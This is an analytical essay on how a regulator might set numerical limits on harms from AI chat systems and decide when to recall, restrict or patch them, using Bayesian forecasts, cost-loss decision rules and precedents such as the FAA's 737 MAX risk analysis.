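A total count of harms leaves out benefits. HSE observes that electricity kills a number of people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Similarly, a chat model that causes 100 harms might prevent more than 100 by persuading people to see a doctor in time. But benefits are much harder to count than harms. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated them from company revenue, a method that would miss much of the value of a scientific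 discovery made with AI. Net benefit can also justify putting a few people in great danger for the convenience of many, which a limit on each person's risk is meant to prevent.

Developers could abuse the argument from substitutes. If A's developer may keep a flawed product in use because a competitor's is worse, neither has much reason to improve. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that if developers measure only the risk a model adds to what competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers already measure added risk against different baselines, one of which is human performance.

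The regulator can reduce the problem by also examining the substitute. If the substitute had 10 million users, its predicted count was 15, which is under the limit. After taking on all of A's users, it would cause 165 harms, and the rule would require a second recall. A patch that halved A's rate of harm would prevent 50 harms without moving any users to another system.

### What writers on AI risk propose

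Most AI developers that have published thresholds define them by capability. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identify a real concern but are not numerical enough to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 7% on setting a risk tolerance. The company's framework only implied how much risk was acceptable, and the reviewers wanted it to state the maximum risk as a probability and severity.

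Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit. Developers would rely mainly on that capability threshold from day to day. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that the underlying risk tolerance become a product of probability and severity, ideally chosen by regulators through a democratic process. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also builds on expected harm, and separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would occur without it. In the terms of the example, these writers favour a severity-weighted total, and the last proposal also subtracts a baseline.

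Koessler and colleagues write mainly about whether to develop or release a model. Their main reason for not relying on risk estimates is that there are few past incidents to learn from. That objection applies mainly to rare catastrophes, because heavy use can reveal how often common harms occur.

### Automatic recall or mandatory review

A binding threshold has two advantages, in Koessler and colleagues' account. It ensures that someone acts on the estimate, and it stops a company from deciding after seeing the number that the risk was acceptable all along. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low number, and A's developer would have several ways to do so:

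- **Splitting the product.** Three versions under different names, each with a third of the users, would have predicted counts of about 33.
- **Shortening the forecast.** Over three months, the predicted count is 25.
- **Narrowing the definition of harm.** If only 40 of the 100 harms led to a hospital stay, a rule that counted hospital stays would spare A.

Established regulators have addressed some of these problems. HSE treats all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity, and an AI regulator could similarly add up the harms from all versions that share a model's weights. Limits can also be adjusted to their scope. Koessler and colleagues report that the US once had separate rocket-launch limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each 30 in a million, and later merged them into one limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum. By the same logic,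 a limit of 50 harms a year would become 12.5 a quarter. To decide what counts as harm, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking whether it would have happened without the model, and perhaps including only direct effects. Harm to users and harm by criminals would then count, while job losses would not. They also suggest bringing in outside assessors, because a company can bias its estimates even when the definitions are fixed.

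An advisory threshold weakens the incentive to cheat, since a count of 49 no longer guarantees that the product stays in use. Most of the safety regimes described here leave room for judgement. The Commission's 2019 guidelines say there is "no automatic link from risk to action". OPSS advises authorities not to decide on the risk level alone, though a serious rating creates a presumption that they will act while gathering more information. HSE calls its numerical criteria guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks", but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites that handle dangerous substances, requires action on intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that safety-critical industries always combine probability estimates with fixed rules.

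The Dutch treatment of industrial sites suggests how to keep regulators from using discretion as an excuse for inaction. Authorities may accept a site whose risk is above the FN line, but they must justify accepting any site, whether its risk is above or below the line. For AI, a predicted count above the limit could oblige the regulator to publish a reasoned decision by a fixed date. A separate limit on individual risk would have to trigger the same duty, because the limit on the total count would never lead to a review of System B.

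The effect of delaying a recall depends on what users would switch to. System A causes about eight harms a month, so if its users had a harmless alternative, a month-long review would allow about eight harms that an immediate recall would have prevented. If they all moved to the substitute in the example, an automatic recall would instead add about four harms for every month it lasted.

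## How prediction uncertainty should enter the decision to recall

Whether a wide prediction interval should make a regulator quicker or slower to recall a product depends on how serious two mistakes would be. A false recall takes the product away from its users when the harm would have stayed below the limit, while a missed recall leaves it in use when the harm goes on to pass the limit. Under decision theory, the regulator weighs the seriousness of each mistake by its probability.

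### Two harms in a million sessions

A developer has monitored 1 million sessions of a new AI system and found 2 serious harms. It expects another 100 million sessions, and the regulator's limit is 300 harms. At the observed rate, the plug-in prediction is 200 harms. If harms occur independently at that rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% prediction interval is about 172 to 228. On these figures, the system looks likely to stay well below the limit.

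Two events are weak evidence about a rate, though, and the true figure could easily be 1 or 5 per million. A Bayesian calculation accounts for this by starting with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates before any data, and then updating those probabilities with the data. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known in advance, has the same effect here as adding half an event to the record. The expected rate becomes 2.5 per million and the expected count 250, with a 95% interval for the count of about 40 to 640. The probability that the count exceeds 300 is about 31%, compared with less than one in a billion in the plug-in calculation.

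The expected count rises above 200 because the true rate can't be far below 2 per million but may be far above it. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely before any data, has the same effect as adding one event to the data, and gives an expected count of 300 and a 42% chance of passing the limit. Both priors are defensible, and with so few events the choice between them changes the forecast by 50 harms. After 200 events in 100 million sessions, it would change the forecast by less than one.

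### When loss is proportional to harm

If every harm costs the same, 600 harms are exactly twice as bad as 300. A recall is then worthwhile when

share of harm averted × cost per harm × expected count > cost of the recall

Any estimate of the share of harm a recall would avert has to account for users who move to a flawed substitute. Suppose that a recall would avert 80% of the harm, that each harm costs $100,000, and that the recall costs $24 million, all of it in lost use. The recall would then break even at 300 harms. At the expected count of 250, it would avert $20 million in harm, which is less than it costs, so the regulator should leave the system in use.

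This rule does not depend on the width of the interval. A mature system with a well-established rate of 2.5 harms per million would have an interval of only about 219 to 281, but the decision would be the same. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reaches the same result in an economic model of risky new products. In that model, if an investigation fails to establish how harmful a product is, it is efficient to allow the product as long as its expected harm does not exceed its total value to the firm and everyone else.

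Uncertainty can still change the decision by shifting the expected count. If the recall cost $18 million, the break-even count would be 225, between the plug-in figure of 200 and the Bayesian figure of 250. A regulator who relied on the plug-in figure would pass up a recall with an average net benefit of $2 million. *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body, calls this kind of gain the expected value of including uncertainty. The shift in the expected count can be much larger when a forecast is as lopsided as the one for heat-exchanger tubes.

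### When the loss depends on passing a limit

Some losses depend mainly on which side of a limit the count falls. Hospitals may be able to treat 300 cases and no more, or a law may attach consequences to a fixed number. Let P be the probability that the count passes the limit. Then

expected cost of recalling = (1 − P) × C_false

expected cost of leaving the system in use = P × C_missed

where C_false is the cost of a false recall and C_missed the cost of a missed one. Recalling has the lower expected cost when

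P > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed recall and a false recall are equally bad, the regulator should recall when passing the limit is more likely than not. With P at 31%, the regulator should recall if a missed recall is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false one. Under the flat prior, the missed recall needs to be only 1.4 times as bad.

The same formula applies to other decisions that depend on a probability. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) applies it to medical screening, where missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and gets a threshold of one-third. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, where wrongly taking a kidney out of the normal order of offers is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in. A kidney should therefore stay in the normal order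 only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

The formula needs a well-calibrated probability. In the screening example, an overconfident model put the risk for one group of patients at 23% when it was 40%. That moved the group below the one-third threshold and erased the whole saving from using the right threshold. Plug-in prediction makes the same error more severely. Its probability of less than one in a billion is too low for any plausible cost ratio to justify a recall.

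Filling in the costs takes some care, because a recall costs money even when it is right. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, use a version of the formula from weather forecasting. In their version, a health authority pays C to prepare for a severe flu season, whether or not one comes, and loses L if one comes and it is unprepared. It should prepare when the probability of a severe season exceeds C/L. The two formulas agree if C_missed is the extra cost of having failed to act, L − C.

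Gerlee and colleagues asked how useful real flu forecasts would have been to such an authority. One model gave a 54.5% chance of a severe season before the only severe one in its record, and 38.5% before one of the six others. An authority with a C/L of 0.5 would have prepared only for the severe season. With a C/L of 0.35, it would also have prepared for one that was not severe. Across several models, the ranking by a standard accuracy score had no clear relationship to the ranking by usefulness, partly because standard scores can penalize forecasts equally for being too high or too low, while the consequences of the two errors differ. One severe season is little evidence about any particular model, but the point about scoring follows from the mathematics, so a regulator should not choose a forecaster of AI harms on accuracy scores alone.

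Forecasters should therefore also give regulators the whole predictive distribution. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, notes that users of a probability forecast can each act at the probability that suits their own costs, whereas users of a single-value forecast can act only when it predicts the event. A developer that reports only a single figure, such as "200 harms", has in effect already made that choice for the regulator.

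The two kinds of loss can lead to opposite decisions on the same forecast. With an expected count of 250 and a break-even count of 300, a regulator following the proportional rule would leave the system in use. A regulator following the limit-based rule would recall it if missing a breach of the limit is three times as bad as a false recall. The limit-based loss is more artificial because it treats 301 harms as being as bad as 640 and far worse than 299. In the example, the count averages about 440 when it passes 300. Unless the harm really does jump at the limit, the proportional loss better describes what a regulator is trying to prevent.

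### The cost ratio hidden in an interval rule

Every rule based on a prediction interval implies a ratio between the loss from a missed recall and the loss from a false one, though regulators who use these rules seldom state it. Recalling a system when the upper end of its 95% interval is above 300 means recalling it when the probability of exceeding 300 is more than 2.5%. That threshold minimizes expected loss only if a missed recall is 39 times as bad as a false one. Waiting until the lower end is above 300 raises the threshold to 97.5%, which implies that a false recall is 39 times as bad as a missed one.

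| Rule | Recall when the probability of passing 300 exceeds | Implied cost of a missed recall, relative to a false one | Decision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of 95% interval | 2.5% | 39 | Recall |
| Upper end of 90% interval | 5% | 19 | Recall |
| More likely than not | 50% | 1 | Leave in use |
| Lower end of 90% interval | 95% | 1/19 | Leave in use |
| Lower end of 95% interval | 97.5% | 1/39 | Leave in use |

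Moving from a 95% to a 90% interval halves the implied ratio, although people usually choose between them out of habit. A ratio of 39 might be reasonable if the flaw kills people and the developer can switch the hosted model back on the following week. It would be hard to defend if the flaw causes minor financial losses and hospitals depend on the system.

Even a central estimate depends on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand* (Finkel and Gray, 2021) points out that using the average of an uncertain risk amounts to judging that overestimates and underestimates of the same size matter equally, and that using any other percentile substitutes a different judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which relies on point estimates for aircraft, has therefore made such a judgement too. Stating the relative weight given to each kind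 of error at least lets critics dispute it.

### What waiting costs and what it can reveal

The regulator can also wait for more data. Another 10 million sessions would be expected to cause about 25 more harms, raising the number observed from 2 to about 27. The relative uncertainty of the harm rate (its standard deviation divided by its mean) would then fall from about 63% to about 19%. A service with 200 million sessions a month would reach 10 million in a day and a half, though finding and confirming the harms could take much longer.

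Whether waiting for more data justifies 25 harms depends on whether the data could change the decision. Suppose the recall costs $24 million, or 24 cents for each lost session, so that it is worthwhile only if the true rate is above 3 harms per million sessions. On present evidence, the regulator would leave the system in use. After 10 million more sessions, it should recall the system if it has seen 31 or more new harms, which has about a 30% chance of happening. Having the option to recall the system later is worth about $2.9 million on average compared with leaving it in use permanently. Learning the true rate immediately and for free would be worth about $3.4 million. The Institute of Medicine calls these two amounts the expected value of sample information and the expected value of perfect information. The regulator can also recall the system as soon as the 31st new harm occurs, without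 waiting for all 10 million sessions.

Waiting can be better than recalling at once, even when an immediate recall looks better than doing nothing. Suppose the recall costs only $16 million, so the break-even count is 200 harms. During the trial, the regulator gives up the chance to avert about 20 harms, worth $2 million, while users keep sessions worth $1.6 million. There is also a 44% chance that 19 or fewer harms will appear, in which case the system should stay deployed. Waiting is therefore worth about $1.9 million more than recalling at once. If the recall cost only $4 million, waiting would be worth about $1.6 million less than recalling at once, because hardly any trial result would justify keeping the system.

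In Figueroa and colleagues' model, too, investigation is most valuable when a product's value is close to its expected harm. They also show that a wider spread of possible harm makes investigation more valuable even if expected harm stays the same. So under proportional loss, the width of the interval matters much more for deciding whether to investigate first than for deciding whether to recall, where it matters little.

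More evidence is sometimes useless because it is very unlikely to change the decision. Finkel and Gray describe a site with contaminated soil and an estimated lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, where the best option is to dig the soil out. Covering it with clean soil would be better only if the risk were about 1 in 100,000. To lower the estimate that far, an experiment would have to reduce the probability that risk rises in proportion to dose to 1% or less, and few experiments could do that. They suggest asking how far new information would have to move the estimate to change the decision.

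Regulators rarely do these calculations. Finkel and Gray blame missing estimates of uncertainty, especially about costs, and officials' reluctance to commit to a list of options in advance. It is also hard to know before doing a study how much it will add to what is known. If an AI developer has kept its logs, it can audit past sessions instead of waiting for new evidence. Auditing 10 million past sessions would provide as much information about a stable rate as watching 10 million new ones, without exposing anyone to further harm.

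### Monitoring, restricting, patching and withdrawing

The calculation so far has compared only full recall with no recall. When other measures are available, the regulator should choose the option with the largest value of harm averted minus cost. The table gives hypothetical figures for the same system, valuing each harm at $100,000 and ignoring the small cost of monitoring.

| Measure | Harm averted | Cost | Best choice when the expected count is |
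|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 0% | – | below 50 |
| Restrict risky uses | 30% | $1.5 million | 50 to 150 |
| Patch | 60% | $6 million | 150 to 900 |
| Withdraw | 80% | $24 million | above 900 |

With 250 expected harms, the net benefit of the patch is $9 million higher than that of monitoring alone. The option to patch also raises the threshold for withdrawal from 300 to 900 expected harms, because withdrawing would avert only another 20% of the harm for another $18 million. A recall rule that ignores the patch and compares the full predicted count with the cost of withdrawal would therefore lead regulators to withdraw systems too readily. If the patch will take weeks to build, the regulator has to decide separately what to do in the meantime, perhaps restricting access until the patch is ready.

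With a limit-based loss, the best choice can also be an option between recalling a system and leaving it alone. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) studies automated medical decisions with a third option, manual review, which has a fixed loss and makes no mistakes. The best policy has two thresholds, with review between them. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false recall, 2 for a missed recall, and 0.3 for a temporary restriction, whether or not the limit would be passed. The restriction is then the best choice whenever the probability of passing the limit is between 15% and 70%. At 31%, the expected loss is 0.62 for leaving the system alone and 0.69 for recalling it. A real restriction would let some harm through, which would narrow the range. If its loss were more than two-thirds, it would never be the best choice.

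Intermediate measures are most open to criticism when the expected count is one that will never occur. Suppose there is a 75% chance that an earlier fix has already removed the flaw, and a 25% chance that it has failed and 1,000 harms will follow. The expected count is again 250, and the table again points to a patch. But if the earlier fix worked, the patch is a waste of money, and if it failed, the system should be withdrawn. Finkel and Gray compare this kind of averaging to evacuating the empty land between two cities when a hurricane may be heading for either one. They recommend comparing what each option would do in each scenario. In this example, that comparison still favours the patch, because harm is proportional to the count and the patch is inexpensive protection in case the earlier fix failed. It also shows that checking whether the earlier fix worked would be worth up to $5 million,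 which is not apparent from the average alone.

The diabetes drug Avandia went through several of these stages, as the Institute of Medicine recounts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999 and asked for further trials. In 2007 a pooled analysis of trials linked it to heart problems. An advisory committee preferred warnings to withdrawal, and the FDA required a warning on the package and a long-term trial of the risk. By 2010 further studies had added to the concern. The FDA's office that monitors drug safety wanted the drug withdrawn, while its office responsible for new drugs wanted stronger warnings and no restrictions. The official in charge attributed the disagreement mostly to uncertainty about the risk. She restricted access until better evidence arrived, noting that the other drug of its type on the US market had shown no similar sign of heart problems.

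The FDA did not formally calculate the uncertainty, so we cannot tell what cost ratio its decision implied. The agency also stopped the trial it had required in 2007. Restricting a product usually reduces both the harm it does and the evidence about it. An AI regulator that limited a system to a few vetted users would learn much less about its effect on everyone else.

### Harm that grows faster than the count

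Under proportional loss, a gamble on the count is no worse than its average. That changes if each additional harm is worse than the one before, for example because emergency services run out of capacity. Suppose that the total loss grows with the square of the count. Since the average of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, the expected loss for the new system is in proportion to

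250² + 25,250 = 87,750

where 25,250 is the variance of its predicted count. For the mature system with a known rate, the variance is only 250 and the result is 62,750. The new system's expected loss is 40% higher, and equals the loss from a certain count of 296, almost at the limit of 300. Here the width of the interval is a reason to recall in its own right.

Another approach is to limit the worst plausible outcomes directly. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers the variance of losses and value-at-risk as well as the expected loss. Value-at-risk is the loss that has only a small, specified probability of being exceeded. At a probability of 2.5% it is 640 harms in the example, so a regulator that capped it at 300 would be applying the upper-bound rule. The cap would also treat worst cases of 700 harms the same as worst cases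 of 70,000.

The objection is that many harms do not accumulate in this way. If 600 unconnected people in different cities each lose their savings to the same flaw, it is hard to see why the last loss should count for more than the first. In some cases harm may grow more slowly than the count, as when the first few incidents destroy public trust and later ones do little further damage. A wide interval would then be a reason to wait before recalling the system. A regulator who wants to give high counts extra weight should therefore be able to name the mechanism that makes harm grow faster than the count.

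### Irreversible harm

The option to reconsider a decision later is worth less if some of the damage will be permanent by then. The Institute of Medicine advises agencies to consider how easily they could reverse a decision. If little would be lost by waiting, research is inexpensive, and a decision would be hard to change later, there is a case for gathering evidence first.

For a hosted AI model, this reasoning often favours an early temporary shutdown, because the developer can restore the model later but cannot reverse a death. Some shutdowns cannot be reversed, though, since a small company may go bankrupt during one and users may rebuild their systems around a competitor. For a model with downloadable weights, the case for caution is strongest before release, when there is the least evidence for a predicted count.

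Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clearer only after they begin, when they are costly to undo. They find that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to re-examine its approval. That commitment would suit hosted models poorly, because they are easy to switch off and can change after release. *Regulation with Experimentation* describes a more suitable arrangement, in which learning continues after a product is adopted and the product is withdrawn once enough bad news has accumulated. The trial's limit of 31 harms is a simple example.

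The argument from irreversibility has limits. Almost every serious harm is permanent for the person who suffers it, including the 25 harms expected from waiting, which are already counted in the calculation. A regulator who gives those 25 extra weight because they are irreversible has to avoid counting them twice.

### Ambiguity aversion and the precautionary principle

Many people would be more comfortable with the mature system than with the new one, even though both are expected to cause 250 harms. This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. In one formal version, a regulator judges each option by the least favourable prior that seems plausible. Suppose a missed recall is twice as bad as a false one, so a recall is justified when the chance of exceeding the limit is above one-third. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance is 31%, just below that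 threshold. If the flat prior is also plausible, the chance may be as high as 42%, and an ambiguity-averse regulator would recall the system.

Critics object that the decision depends on which priors are on the list, since a pessimistic enough prior would rule out any new product. The same caution about ambiguity could also favour keeping the present model if the most likely substitute is an even newer one with no record. Finkel and Gray describe how manufacturers replaced the chemical bisphenol A with similar chemicals that nobody had officially assessed. For till-receipt paper, the US Environmental Protection Agency's evaluation indicated that the change may have increased the risk.

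When nobody can defend any set of probabilities, the Institute of Medicine recommends robust methods, which look for a decision with acceptable results across many scenarios. It warns of the temptation to pick out the pessimistic scenarios. The dispute in the example would also be short-lived, because after 10 million more sessions and 25 more harms, the two priors would give expected rates of 2.50 and 2.55 harms per million sessions.

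The precautionary principle is a legal and political response to the same discomfort. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The rules derived above satisfy this version, since none of them requires certainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies international law to AI, distinguishes two readings of the principle. The weaker reading permits restrictions without requiring them, while the stronger one makes developers prove their products safe.

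Figueroa and colleagues credit precautionary bans with averting severe harm from thalidomide in the United States and from ozone-depleting gases. They consider bans on genetically modified crops and the sweetener cyclamate overreactions, because little harm came to light in places that allowed these products. In their model, a ban without proof is efficient when the expected harm exceeds the product's total value. But an agency responsible for protecting consumers may ignore the producer's losses. If $6 million of the $24 million cost of the recall were the developer's lost profit, such an agency would weigh a cost of $18 million against a benefit of $20 million, and would recall a system that society would do better to keep. An agency that can ban without proof may also be tempted to skip the investigation.

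### Who should bear the burden of proof

An interval rule also determines who loses when evidence is missing. Under a lower-bound rule, the product stays in use until the regulator has shown that it is dangerous, so a developer can benefit from monitoring less. Suppose a system's true rate is 5 harms per million sessions, or 500 harms over the period. If the developer monitors 1 million sessions and finds 5 harms, the lower end of the interval is about 190 and the system stays in use. If it monitors 10 million and finds 50, the lower end is about 370 and the regulator recalls the system. Finkel and Gray see the same pattern in chemicals regulation, where substances without an official risk estimate are "innocent until proven guilty" and their makers gain from delay.

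An upper-bound rule reverses the incentive, because a developer with a safe product can lower the upper end of the prediction by collecting more data. But the rule is harsh on new systems. After half a million sessions with no harms, a system still has an upper end of about 500. It would need about 840,000 harm-free sessions to bring that within the total budget of 300, and a recall would prevent it from accumulating them. The regulator could avoid this problem by approving use in stages. For the next 10 million sessions alone, the upper end is only about 50, well within the budget, and the developer could apply for more sessions once the new data were in.

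Most proposals for AI place the burden on developers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) says these proposals share the reasoning that providers know more about their models than regulators do and should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. It also proves that this approach cannot work for every standard a regulator might set. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers present structured evidence of safety, and adds that governments would need the expertise to check it.

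Figueroa and colleagues are less sure that one answer fits every industry. They would assign the investigation to whichever side can do it at lower cost. A company's costs include slower innovation, and a regulator may lack the expertise. They also find that if the regulator leaves products of unknown harm on the market, a firm that uncovers harm in its own product only exposes itself to fines. If the regulator bans such products but takes all the profit in fines once the harm is known, the firm again gains nothing by investigating. To give firms a reason to investigate, the law has to depart from what would otherwise be the best decision, for instance by threatening a ban even when the expected harm is small.

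That model assumes the firm may choose how much to investigate. A law could limit that choice by requiring every developer to monitor a minimum number of sessions and report what it finds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that duties to produce information are usually much lighter than rules about the product itself, and that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. The regulator could also replace the Jeffreys prior with one based on comparable systems. If those systems averaged 4 harms per million sessions, a developer that collected no data would start with an expected count of 400, and would have to monitor its own system to show that it was safer than the others.

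## Aircraft: a numerical guideline for predicted accidents, and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already compares predicted accidents with a numerical guideline, using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) for airliners and business jets in service. When a crash, a defective part or a maintenance check reveals a possible fault, FAA engineers estimate how many deaths or fatal accidents it would cause if nobody corrected it. They did this for the Boeing 737 MAX in December 2018, five weeks after one had crashed in Indonesia. The prediction was about 770 times the guideline, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying until a second one crashed in March 2019.

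### How the FAA calculates the risk

After the two crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of TARAM. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), gives the general formula as

fleet risk = expected occurrences × probability of an unsafe outcome × severity

An occurrence is one instance of the fault, such as a short circuit in a control box. To estimate the number of occurrences, engineers multiply the rate of occurrence by the total hours the affected aircraft will fly before retirement, including aircraft not yet built. If the part wears out with age, they typically use a Weibull curve instead, as Tian and colleagues did for the 9,920 units. The second factor is the probability that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome, such as a crash. It accounts for everything else that has to go wrong, which can include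 pilot error. Severity is the share of people on board who die in that kind of outcome, averaged over past accidents.

The product is a number of "weighted events". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one event, and a crash that kills half of them counts as half an event. Multiplying weighted events by the number of seats gives the expected deaths.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 8 hours a day, will log about 58 million hours over the next 20 years. A fault that occurs once in a million flight hours will therefore occur about 58 times. If one occurrence in 1,000 ends in a crash, and such crashes kill half the people on board, the fleet risk is 58 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.029 weighted events. With 180 seats per aircraft, that is about 5 deaths.

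The formula requires the rate of an event, but a design error is present in every aircraft all the time. In a draft revision of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, the FAA tells engineers to count another event on the path to the accident, which could be the sensor failure that triggers the error. Similarly, a flaw in a chat model is present in every session, so an analyst could count the prompts that expose it.

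### The guideline values

The table gives the values in the draft handbook.

| Measure | Guideline | What passing it prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life of the fleet, with no correction | 3 deaths for aircraft with 150 or more seats, 0.02 weighted events for smaller ones | The FAA considers ordering a correction |
| Individual risk, with no correction | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The same, even if the fleet risk is acceptable |
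| Fleet risk while a fix is under way | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic crash | The FAA looks for a faster fix |
| Individual risk while a fix is under way | 1 in a million per flight hour | The FAA considers urgent action and keeps passenger flights to a minimum |
| Individual risk while a fix is under way | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | The aircraft should not carry commercial passengers at all |

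The 2011 handbook, in force during the 737 MAX case, had the same individual limits. Its lifetime fleet guideline was 0.02 weighted events for passenger fleets of any size and 0.04 for other operations. The limit of 3 deaths applied only while a fix was under way.

A guideline of 0.02 is very strict. It amounts to about a 1 in 50 chance that the fault will ever cause a crash that kills everyone on board, because an expected count that small nearly equals the probability of at least one such crash. For an aircraft with 150 seats, the two versions of the guideline agree, because 0.02 × 150 = 3 expected deaths.

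For most airliners, the fleet guideline is also stricter than the individual one. If all flights are equally risky, a fault at the individual limit of 1 in 10 million per hour reaches the fleet guideline of 0.02 weighted events after 200,000 flight hours. Seven aircraft flying 8 hours a day would fly that many hours in ten years. The hypothetical fault above exceeds the fleet guideline even though its individual risk is 200 times below the limit. The individual guideline mainly protects people on rare aircraft types, or on flights that are riskier than the rest of their fleet.

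An FAA Corrective Action Review Board decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Its options are an emergency directive, a rule that takes effect before public comment, and an ordinary rule that takes effect after comment. To inform that choice, engineers calculate how long expected deaths would take to reach the limit for the period of the fix. In the example, this would take more than 11 years, so an ordinary rule would be enough. However, the FAA treats the limit as a maximum and wants a fix as soon as reasonably practical.

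The guideline's numbers came more from experience than from a theory of acceptable risk. According to the National Academies, they broadly match values that some FAA branches had used in a long trial, where the results fitted the decisions those branches were making. They are based on accident rates from 2002 to 2006, when a passenger's average risk of death on US airliners was about 1 in 100 million per flight hour. Under the guideline, aircraft should stop carrying passengers when the risk reaches a thousand times that level.

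### The forecast for the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea. A faulty reading from one sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to give pilots instructions for recovering from such a dive. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* notes that the directive did not name MCAS.

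On 3 December, the FAA completed its TARAM analysis, which estimated the crashes and deaths that would occur if the directive stayed in place but nobody changed MCAS. The Columbian reports an estimate of 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of a fleet that the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the 737 MAX crashes, puts that life at 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45. The figures may differ because each aircraft would fly for 30 years and Boeing would keep building them for 15.

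A review board considered the analysis on 11 December, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, raising the death toll from the two accidents to 346. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA finished a further TARAM analysis on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day. It told FlightGlobal that this analysis supported the grounding.

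Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the December forecast had not been enough. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. Any prediction close to 10 would also have been hundreds of times the guideline.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, said the December analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. The number of crashes expected before the fix arrives matters more for that decision than the number expected over 30 years.

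A rough calculation shows how different the two numbers were. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. About 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until then would accumulate about 270 aircraft-years, with 0.03 expected crashes and about 5 expected deaths, compared with a limit of 3 deaths for that period. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that by the time of the second crash, Boeing was aiming for 12 April. A fix in service by then would have reduced expected deaths to about 2.5. Both estimates of deaths would be higher if the 30 years covered the whole period from the first delivery to the last retirement.

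So the forecast was far above the guideline for ordering a fix, but close to the guideline for how long the fix could take. This may be what Boeing meant when it told FlightGlobal that the timeline was "fully consistent" with the FAA's analysis and process. A predicted 15.4 crashes was enough to require new software but did not by itself lead to a grounding. Under the draft handbook's limit of 1 death for preventing a second catastrophic crash, even the April date would have been too late.

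The date of the fix was also a forecast, and it was badly wrong. In December 2019 the FAA still had not approved the new software, no doubt partly because the second crash had brought closer scrutiny.

An AI regulator would have to make the same distinction when a patch is on the way. Shutting down the chat service with 60 predicted harms per quarter until the patch arrived would prevent fewer than five harms if that took a week, but could prevent all 60 if it took three months. The regulator would therefore need to examine the developer's promised date as carefully as the rate of harm.

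### The assumption about pilots

The December forecast assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within 10 seconds, amid what DeFazio called a "cacophony" of alarms. The House committee considers this far too optimistic, since one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. One slow response does not establish a failure rate, and the committee was writing after the second crash. But the FAA probably lacked good evidence for its assumed failure rate of 1 in 100 too. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had arrived at the same figure in a different analysis by asking several FAA pilots, whose answers varied hugely, and choosing an average.

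The formula multiplies its terms, so an error in this probability changes the result by the same factor. The table uses the rough rate of one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years and scales it for other assumptions about crews.

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected deaths by July 2019 | Chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
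| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 54 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 270 | 37% |

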